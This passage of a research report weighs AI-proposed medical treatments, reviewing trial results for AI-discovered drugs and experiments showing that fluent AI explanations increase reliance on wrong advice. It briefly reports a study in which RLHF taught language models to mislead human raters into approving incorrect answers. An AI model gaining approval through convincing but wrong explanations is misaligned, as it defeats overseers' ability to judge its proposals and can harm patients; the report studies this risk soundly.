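A weak mechanism can be a good reason to doubt a positive trial. Tonelli and Williamson describe drotrecogin alfa, a drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drug succeeded in its first large trial, but the published report contained long speculation about how it might work, and many doctors were slow to use it. Their hesitation was shown to be right only when later trials found no benefit, and the drug left the market.

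The analogy also assumes that both materials are sound. Howick points out that bloodletting had both kinds of support. The theory of the four humours explained why it should work, and doctors had watched patients recover after being bled.

### Parachutes

People who think doctors ask for too many trials often bring up parachutes. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a joke article in the BMJ that reported searching for randomised trials of parachutes and finding none. Its serious point was that some interventions are so obviously effective that testing them would be absurd.

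A treatment that doctors compare to a parachute may not work. In *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, Xu and Prasad (2022) examined articles that cited the parachute joke, or a later parody of it, between 2016 and 2020. They found 21 that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had tested 14 of these practices in randomised trials. Xu and Prasad judged that the trials refuted seven, including hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, supported five and gave mixed results for two.

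Even the five successes had much smaller benefits than a parachute, which reduces the risk of death by more than 99 percentage points. The largest benefit came from a treatment for low blood platelets, which raised the share of patients who responded from 3% to 47%. The smallest came from a clot-dissolving treatment for stroke, which cut the share left disabled from 52.4% to 45.2%. The stroke benefit is well worth having, but no one could have seen it without a careful comparison.

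Some of the refutations are debatable. One article had said that scanning critically ill patients is common sense, and Xu and Prasad count this as refuted by a trial that compared immediate whole-body scans with more selective scanning, even though both groups could have scans. The sample is also unrepresentative, because people mostly use the parachute analogy to defend treatments that someone has challenged, not undisputed ones such as setting a broken leg. The figures therefore can't show how many treatments are as clearly effective as a parachute, but they do show that a doctor's conviction is very weak evidence that a disputed treatment is one of them.

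A more basic problem with using this argument to defend acting on mechanisms is that people trust parachutes because of outcome evidence. Many people have jumped with one and lived, while almost everyone who falls from a great height without one dies. The difference is so large that nobody needs a randomised trial. A new design with a plausible mechanism has no such record. In 1912 the tailor Franz Reichelt died jumping from the Eiffel Tower in a parachute suit he had made.

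A few medical treatments have had early results so strong that a randomised trial may not be needed to show that they work. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, in patients with a particular type of rectal cancer. In the first 12 patients treated, every tumour disappeared on all the usual tests, and none of the patients had needed surgery, chemotherapy or radiation. Such tumours hardly ever disappear without treatment, so it is reasonable to ask whether a randomised trial is necessary to show that the drug works, though not how long the benefit lasts. The case for skipping the trial rests on these patients' outcomes. Before anyone had been treated, the antibody had only a good mechanism, as do many cancer drugs that fail.

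### A mechanism and no outcome data

The four positions differ less than the dispute suggests on a proposal supported only by a mechanism. Followers of evidence-based medicine would rank it at the bottom and ask for a trial. Solomon would call it a candidate for a trial. Russo and Williamson would say it lacks half of the necessary evidence, and Tonelli and Williamson say that the importance of mechanisms doesn't remove the need for clinical studies. Howick could in principle approve it, but only if researchers already knew how every relevant mechanism responds to the treatment, which they almost never do for a new drug. All of them would accept a good mechanism as a reason to run a trial.

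An overseer may still act sooner. The four positions concern when someone may claim to know that a treatment works, and people sometimes have to act without knowing. A doctor may reasonably give an untested drug to a patient who will otherwise die within weeks. The mechanism explains why the doctor picked that drug over another, but most of the justification comes from how little the patient has to lose.

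## How have interventions proposed by AI fared when tested?

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that an AI system had discovered or designed, according to *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a list kept by the news site AIAIAI.FYI. This is only weak evidence against AI so far, because drugs designed by AI have not been in human trials for long. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, dates the first such trial to January 2020, and drugs often take longer than the almost seven years since then to reach the market. But enough AI-discovered or AI-designed drugs have finished early trials to allow a rough comparison with ordinary drugs.

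### What "AI-discovered" means

An AI system may have chosen a drug's target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on), designed a drug for a target that people had already chosen, or proposed a new use for an old drug. In the example of the invented tablet, an AI could have suggested that protein P causes strokes, designed a chemical that lowers P, or noticed that an existing gout medicine lowers it.

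If doctors already knew that lowering P prevents strokes, a successful AI-designed tablet would show that the AI was good at chemistry, but not that it could tell which mechanisms matter. A trial tests that ability only if the AI chose the target or proposed the new use.

Most counts of AI drugs combine all of these kinds. Roland reports that small companies most often use AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and less often to find the target. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that old drugs with new uses dominated the AI drugs in trials before 2020, and that the other kinds have grown faster since.

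### More passes in Phase 1, but not in Phase 2

The best-known figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which examined the drugs of companies built around AI. It found that 80% to 90% succeeded in Phase 1, far above the industry's usual rate, and about 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which is typical for the industry. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the counts behind these percentages as 21 of 24 drugs in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2.

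Ten drugs are too few to show much. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. If AI drugs passed Phase 2 at the 28% rate that Citeline gives for all drugs, four or more out of ten would still pass about 30% of the time.

The gap between the phases makes sense, because Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* infers that AI is good at producing molecules with drug-like properties but has not yet improved the odds that acting on the target will help patients. Bender and colleagues, summarised in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, offer the less flattering explanation that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish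 between them, partly because, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, companies apply the AI label loosely and supplied many of the results themselves.

Newer figures follow the same pattern. Roland reports that in the latest three years, small companies' AI programmes succeeded 75% of the time in Phase 1, and in Phase 2 they succeeded as often as those of similar companies that don't use AI. Too few of the drugs have completed Phase 3 to calculate a rate. A 2026 conference analysis cited by IntuitionLabs counted 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and only 8 Phase 2.

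A higher Phase 1 success rate is useful even if the ideas behind the drugs are no better. If 87% of AI drugs passed Phase 1 and then did as well as Citeline's average drug, about 12% would reach approval instead of 6.7%. But an overseer deciding whether to believe an AI's account of a disease should look at Phase 2 results, where AI drugs have shown no clear advantage so far.

### When the AI chose the target

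The most encouraging result for an AI-chosen target comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software identified the protein TNIK, which researchers had mostly studied in cancer, as a target and then helped design a molecule that blocks it.

In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico describes a trial that randomised 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. Blood levels of a protein involved in making collagen, the main material of scars, fell most in the same high-dose group, as expected from the proposed mechanism.

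The groups were small, so the averages are imprecise. The 95% range for the high dose runs from a gain of 10.9 ml to one of 185.9 ml, and for the placebo from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. The difference between the groups, calculated roughly from these ranges, is about 119 ml, but it could be anywhere from about zero to 250 ml. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that lasts years. A Phase 3 trial, which gave its first patient the drug in September 2026, should settle the matter. It will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients, and AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

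Verge Genomics had a much worse result with VRG50635, a drug its AI platform had identified for the nerve disease ALS. According to IntuitionLabs, the drug missed its main efficacy goal in an early trial. The company had expected it to lower the blood level of a protein that damaged nerves release, but the level rose. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

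BenevolentAI, a British company, had a similar disappointment with BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the drug was safe but missed its targets for reducing itch and inflammation. AI drugs usually follow this pattern, proving safe but ineffective.

### When the AI proposed a new use

AI's best result so far came from the same company, BenevolentAI. In February 2020, its researchers used its software to look for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19, and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib. They thought the drug might block an enzyme that helps the virus enter cells, and should also reduce the inflammation that damages the lungs. In the RECOVERY trial, baricitinib lowered the death rate among hospital patients from about 14% to 12%. In 2022, the FDA approved it for hospitalized COVID-19 patients who need oxygen or more intensive breathing support.

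So the claim that no AI drug has been approved is true only if it excludes new uses for old drugs. It is harder to say how much credit the AI deserves. Its distinctive suggestion was that baricitinib would keep the virus out of cells, but the benefit probably came mostly from calming the immune system, as it did with two other drugs that worked in the same trial. Doctors might well have tried baricitinib for its effect on the immune system alone.

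Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, took existing compounds into trials for two rare diseases. One compound, REC-994, was for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain that can bleed. In a Phase 2 trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. But *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the trial found the drug safe, with little evidence that it worked. Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other programmes in May 2025. Lesion size on a scan is a surrogate outcome, and a favourable difference in one surrogate was evidently not enough for the company to continue.

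Recursion's other compound, REC-4881, is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps, some of which turn into cancer. IntuitionLabs reports that the total amount of polyps fell by a median of 43% after 13 weeks and 53% after 25. Both figures are measured against the patients' own starting points rather than a comparison group. Polyps in this disease don't usually shrink that much by themselves, so the drug probably contributed to the reduction. It is still unknown whether it prevents cancer or spares patients an operation.

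### When the AI helped to design the molecule

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that may soon be called the first approved AI drug, is hardly a test of AI's ideas about disease. It blocks the protein TYK2, as does deucravacitinib, which was already on the market. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib by combining physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The company's head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

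Zasocitinib looks very good as a medicine. Its two main Phase 3 trials had 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, *Q&A*, 2026). After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In a later trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on the older drug deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Approval would be good evidence that computers can help to improve a drug for a proven target.

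### Co-Scientist and the scarred liver

Vorinostat, the cancer drug that Google's Co-Scientist proposed for liver scarring, is at a much earlier stage than any of these. The Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz asked the system for testable ideas about how epigenetic changes contribute to scarring. These chemical changes make genes more or less active without altering the genes themselves.

Myofibroblasts, the cells that produce most of the scar, form when certain genes become active in other liver cells. Co-Scientist suggested that chemical tags on the DNA, and on the proteins it winds around, control this change, so drugs that interfere with the tags might prevent it. The system named three targets: HDAC, which removes one kind of tag; BRD4, which binds to that tag; and DNMT1, which adds another kind to the DNA.

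For comparison, Peltz chose two other epigenetic targets from the literature, for reasons at least as good as the AI's. Drugs against one of them, EZH2, had already reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. The other, SMARCA2/4, interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers.

Guan and colleagues then tested drugs against all five targets in liver organoids. They had engineered the cells to glow when they made collagen, so they could measure scarring by the amount of light.

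| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Effect on scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked it |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked it |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | None, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | None |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | None |

Two of the AI's three targets worked, and neither of the scientist's two did. Five targets are too few to show who is better at choosing them. If two of the five work, randomly assigning three to the AI and two to the scientist would give the AI both working targets three times in ten. The AI also had human help, since Gottweis and colleagues say experts selected its three targets from its top-ranked hypotheses.

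The five targets were part of a wider test of 25 drugs. Guan and colleagues highlight five drugs that reduced scarring: vorinostat, one of the BRD4 drugs, and three that were already known to do so. There was earlier evidence for vorinostat too, which had made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced scarring in rodents. The AI picked out a neglected idea from a very large literature, which is useful but less remarkable than inventing one.

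Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". That figure, the most quoted from the study, measures changes in how the cells packed their DNA, not the amount of scar. The BRD4 drug prevented only 43% of those changes and still blocked scarring, so the percentage is a poor measure of how well a drug blocks scarring, even in a dish.

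Guan and colleagues also added each drug at the same time as the protein that triggers scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scars from forming. Most patients already have years of scarring when they see a doctor, and a drug that prevents new scars may do little for existing ones. None of these experiments shows whether vorinostat shrinks existing scars in a person, whether people with liver disease could take it for years, or whether it would prevent liver failure.

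### Leukaemia drugs in a dish

Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory. The team then asked for candidates that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them stopped the cells from growing.

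Binimetinib, the most potent drug in the first group, shows how little such a test can prove. It acted on most of the leukaemia cells at very low concentrations, but an earlier Phase 2 trial had found limited benefit in leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, on the grounds that their disease might respond differently. That may be right, but someone could make the same argument for any drug with disappointing trial results, and only another trial can show whether it is correct here.

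KIRA6, the one success among the newer ideas, was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against the non-cancerous cells used for comparison. But two of the other three leukaemia cell types were less sensitive to it than the non-cancerous cells. A dose high enough to kill those cancers might damage healthy tissue even more.

### Good on paper

Drug trials are slow, so the best direct comparison of AI and human proposals comes from language technology, where researchers can carry out an idea in a few weeks. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in the field and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing them up, and 58 reviewers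 then scored the results. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew which ideas came from the AI.

Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas on paper. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | AI, on paper | AI, carried out | Human, on paper | Human, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
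| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas when judged as written proposals, but lower after researchers carried the ideas out. The final difference could be due to chance when each idea counts as one data point, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant.

One reason the AI ideas fell further is that the AI tended to propose expensive studies with human volunteers, which the researchers replaced with automatic checks. This happened to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion. Si and colleagues think a larger reason is that people who judge an idea on paper tend to assume it will work. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the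 method had worked, and they noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned when the ideas were only on paper.

The experiment covered only ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind today's systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey from September 2026, found no later results for this test. The gaps may well be narrower for newer models, but better models won't stop human reviewers from assuming success.

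Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *IdeaTaste*, though nobody carried out the ideas. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to the end of 2025, and compared them with papers published in 2026. The comparison favours the humans, whose papers described finished work, and the models included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, good presentation was a poor sign of a good idea, since experts in a blind review rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success.

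### Should AI proposals be better or worse than human ones?

The best argument for using AI to propose interventions is that it can read far more than any person. Vorinostat is a good example, since few liver specialists follow cancer drug research closely enough to notice a handful of relevant papers. A system that reads both fields can connect them, and new uses for old drugs often depend on such connections.

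Zhong and colleagues found that experts rated AI proposals lowest when no human paper shared their ideas, so most of these unusual proposals were probably not good ideas that people had missed. AI may also explore less widely than its reading would allow. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI ideas with human papers that built on the same earlier work. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the front of research in the following year, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. This is weak evidence about quality, because ideas on fashionable topics can be wrong, but it counts against the view that AI freely explores areas people overlook.

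The literature itself is a bigger problem. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, lacks systematic access to negative results, and may repeat findings that were never sound. A human specialist reads the same biased journals, but may also have heard from a colleague that a drug failed in three laboratories that never published the result, which an AI system that reads only papers will miss.

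An AI can also write a good case for almost any candidate. A person's difficulty explaining why a drug should work is a useful warning, which is lost when an AI writes the explanation fluently. AI also makes it easy to produce more candidates, and a larger search brings in more false leads.

This evidence doesn't show whether today's AI proposals are better or worse than a good scientist's. The drugs now finishing Phase 2 came from systems that are several years old. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to produce better hypotheses, and they may be right, but it will take years to get results from patients.

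### Ordinary care

Most medical suggestions from AI are far more ordinary than a new drug. A study in NEJM AI, described in TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 notes from real outpatient and emergency visits. The models wrote care plans, which the researchers priced at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. Even the model with the least expensive plans averaged $209, more than twice the doctors' figure.

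Tests accounted for almost half of the difference. Doctors had ordered no tests in about two-thirds of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those, often routine blood counts and cholesterol checks. The models also recommended prescriptions and specialist referrals two to five times as often as doctors did. Each suggestion presumably had a sensible reason, since there is nearly always one for an extra blood test.

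The doctors had seen the patients and the models had only the notes, so some of the models' extra caution was reasonable. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and caught something the doctor had left out. But the study compared plans and prices without measuring patients' health, so it can't show how many of the added tests would have helped anyone. Models told to be extremely unwilling to spend money produced cheaper plans, but these still cost more than the doctors' own.

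## Do persuasive AI explanations make people act too soon?

AI systems can argue well for almost any proposal, so the risk of adopting one too soon depends partly on how people judge explanations. Psychologists were studying this long before there were chatbots.

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues at Yale published *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They described well-known psychological findings, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. They paired each finding with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated it. Some explanations also included a sentence about the brain that did nothing to explain the finding, for example that scans show activity in the frontal lobes.

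Eighty-one participants with no training in neuroscience found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, especially when the explanations were bad. Twenty-two students on a neuroscience course were also swayed, but the 48 experts were not.

Later studies mostly confirmed the result. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations. Adding pictures of brains did not increase the effect. Michael and colleagues (2013) had already found that such pictures had little or no effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

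Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar effect in other sciences. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. This should worry overseers, because a mechanism usually explains something in terms of smaller parts. An explanation that traces a scarred liver to chemical tags on DNA may seem satisfying partly because it reaches the molecular level.

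These experiments measured how satisfying people found an explanation, and someone can be satisfied with an explanation without acting on it.

### Why an AI's explanation might persuade more

Language models write without the hesitation that would show a person was unsure, and they are also good at persuasion in general. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, review earlier work in which models were as persuasive as humans, and in one experiment more persuasive. Models seem to persuade better with logical reasoning than with emotional appeals, and a proposed mechanism is mostly logical reasoning.

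Training may make the problem worse. AI companies often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. If a wrong answer convinces them, the training rewards it. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, people approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text and about 18 points more often on programming problems, although the model had not become better at either task.

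The people in that experiment had little time, and the models are now old. Companies also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which rewards being right. But nobody can check whether an untested drug works until a trial ends, so anyone who rates the proposal before then can reward only how convincing it looks.

### The medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how explanations affect medical decisions. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 exam cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 points of probability among five drugs, only one of which was correct, then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. They earned more money for more accurate probabilities. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw only the AI's recommendation, while the others also saw a paragraph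 of medical reasoning. The AI was right 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for the students on a similar test without help.

When the AI was right, explanations raised the average rate at which students gave the correct drug, from 87.4% among those who saw no explanation to 93.7% among those who saw one. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered that rate from 14.3% to 9.4%.

The effect depended heavily on whether the student started with the right answer. The table shows the average probability students assigned to the correct drug after the advice.

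| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations most helped students who had been wrong and most harmed students who had been right. But a recommendation without an explanation also did a lot of damage. The students in the third row had favoured the correct drug, and after one line of wrong advice they gave it only 35.7%.

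Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate each student must have believed the AI to be. For example, a student who raises the recommended drug from 30% to 85% acts as if the AI is right about 77% of the time. On average, students who saw wrong advice acted as if the AI were right 76% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one. Both figures are slightly above the AI's true accuracy of 73%. When the advice was right, the figures were 84% and 88%.

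Some students saw the AI's uncertainty, for example "70% drug B, 30% drug A", instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues report that this made explanations more harmful. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small enough to be chance and the students who saw probabilities were more accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had more room to drop. Even with an explanation, they chose the correct drug 11.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, slightly more often than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (10.4%).

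### Other experiments with wrong advice

Explanations written to be more persuasive don't necessarily persuade people more. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

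The explanations didn't noticeably change how often people were right. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The mildly persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. An overseer who watches for persuasive language could therefore miss the most influential explanations.

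In a further, unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. This would explain why accuracy stayed the same even though the AI was right about 70% of the time. Participants also learned after every choice whether they had been right, which an overseer of an untested drug can't do.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with factual questions. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the AI also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers therefore seem to notice some faults that are visible in an explanation. But a mechanism that leaves out a pathway usually has no visible contradiction,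 and its sources may all be genuine.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

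Doctors offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

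The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also didn't compare advice with and without explanations. It does show that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have learned to look for errors and are free to ignore the AI.

People relied too much on computers even before computers could write fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists' ratings were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggested category was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops are far larger than the effect of explanations on the medical students. Removing the explanation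 will therefore solve only a small part of the problem for an overseer worried mainly about overreliance.

### Evidence on the other side

The best recent case for explanations comes from a study of used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The AI's advice was right for 12 of the 16 cars. Explanations raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They also lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice, from 40.0% to 37.7%, but a drop that small could easily be chance.

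This is a better result than the medical students', and explanations increased the overall share of correct decisions by about 3 points. But it doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, and Mishra and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. Each participant saw only four cars with wrong advice, compared with twelve with right advice, so the experiment was much less likely to detect an effect on wrong advice. The results are compatible with explanations making people more likely to follow advice by the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

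In another part of the same experiment, some participants saw the AI's overall advice along with the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the technical details. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not these two verdicts agreed. People still became more willing to follow the AI when the verdicts agreed, while disagreement had no effect. Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts reduced how often people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. An AI's case for a drug often has several supporting arguments, and an overseer may be just as impressed by their agreement, even if they all rest on the same mistaken theory.

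Experienced doctors sometimes trust AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 family doctors in Denmark to estimate whether patients in written cases had a urinary infection. The doctors then saw a test result, presented either as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test. The researchers told them how accurate the test was, and the accuracy was the same for both. The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI.

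Two details make this less reassuring. Doctors who ignored the AI tended to be sceptical of it and worried about its lack of transparency. A fluent explanation might remove that worry without making the AI more accurate. Scepticism about the AI also didn't make doctors cautious about treatment. They gave too little weight to AI predictions that a patient had no infection, so they prescribed more antibiotics than after an equally informative negative dipstick test.

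People can also make worse decisions by ignoring good AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which some doctors could use a language model to diagnose written cases and others could not. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results for the 50 doctors. Those with the model scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model by itself scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently didn't take much of its good advice.

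*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes on patients whose care involved a chatbot with their notes on other patients. A computer could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The results suggest that the large effects in some laboratory experiments may not occur in ordinary practice. The paper also calls them compelling evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, which seems too strong because the comparison would not detect a doctor who accepted advice similar to what doctors usually write.

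The results conflict less than they seem to, because people may give AI advice too little weight on average and still give it more weight when it comes with an explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions but explanations added no further benefit. None of these experiments gives good evidence that a fluent explanation, by itself, helps people recognise wrong advice.

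### When do explanations do more harm than good?

If explanations make people accept good and bad advice more readily, their overall effect depends on how often the advice is good. We can use the medical students' results to estimate how often it must be good for explanations to help more than they harm.

Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. Explanations add 6.3 points in those cases and take away 4.9 in the rest, so on average they help only if

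6.3*p* > 4.9(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44.

So explanations help only if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 73% of the time, and its explanations produced an average gain of 3.3 points. If only 14% of its recommendations were right, which is the share of working drugs on the shortlist in the earlier screening example, the same two effects would produce an average loss of 3.3 points. At 7%, roughly the share of drugs entering human trials that reach approval, the loss would be 4.1 points.

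Allowing for chance in both measurements, the true figure for these students could be from about 27% to 60%, not exactly 44%. The used-car experiment gives about 33%, but its estimate of the effect on wrong advice is too uncertain for the 33% to mean much.

There are also several reasons why the calculation may not carry over to untested treatments.

The students' cases came from an exam, so one of the five drugs was always correct. An untested proposal may be for a disease that no existing drug treats well, where rejecting a bad proposal doesn't lead the overseer to a good treatment. The students could also use what they had learned about the drugs, but nobody has such knowledge of a new treatment. The table above shows how much this can matter. When an explanation accompanied wrong advice, students who had been right lost about 14 points, while those who had been wrong lost about one because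 they had little left to lose.

The calculation also assumes that people would respond to explanations the same way if the AI were usually wrong, which may not be true. An overseer who knows that most new drugs fail may read each explanation with more suspicion than a student who sees an AI get most answers right. But an overseer may wait years to find out that a proposal was bad, and so has much less chance to become suspicious than a student who can learn the right answer straight after an exam.

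The calculation treats a point of misplaced confidence as equally harmful whether the advice is good or bad. If a point lost on bad advice does three times as much harm as a point gained on good advice does good, the AI has to be right 70% of the time before explanations help. If it does a third as much harm, 21% is enough. An unproven drug with serious side effects is closer to the first case, and a cheap, harmless treatment for a fatal disease is closer to the second.

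Finally, an explanation can contain useful information. A specialist who reads that a drug works by blocking an enzyme may know that the enzyme is absent from the diseased organ and reject the proposal. An overseer who refused to read explanations would miss such problems. The 44% shows that explanations which help people use a fairly accurate AI can become harmful when the same AI proposes things that mostly don't work, but it is not a rule for deciding when to hide explanations.

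### Sixty patients and a useless drug

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 doctors to test whether those who adopt a bad proposal notice their mistake once they see what happens to their patients.

The doctors imagined they were treating a rare disease with a drug whose effectiveness was still unproven. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

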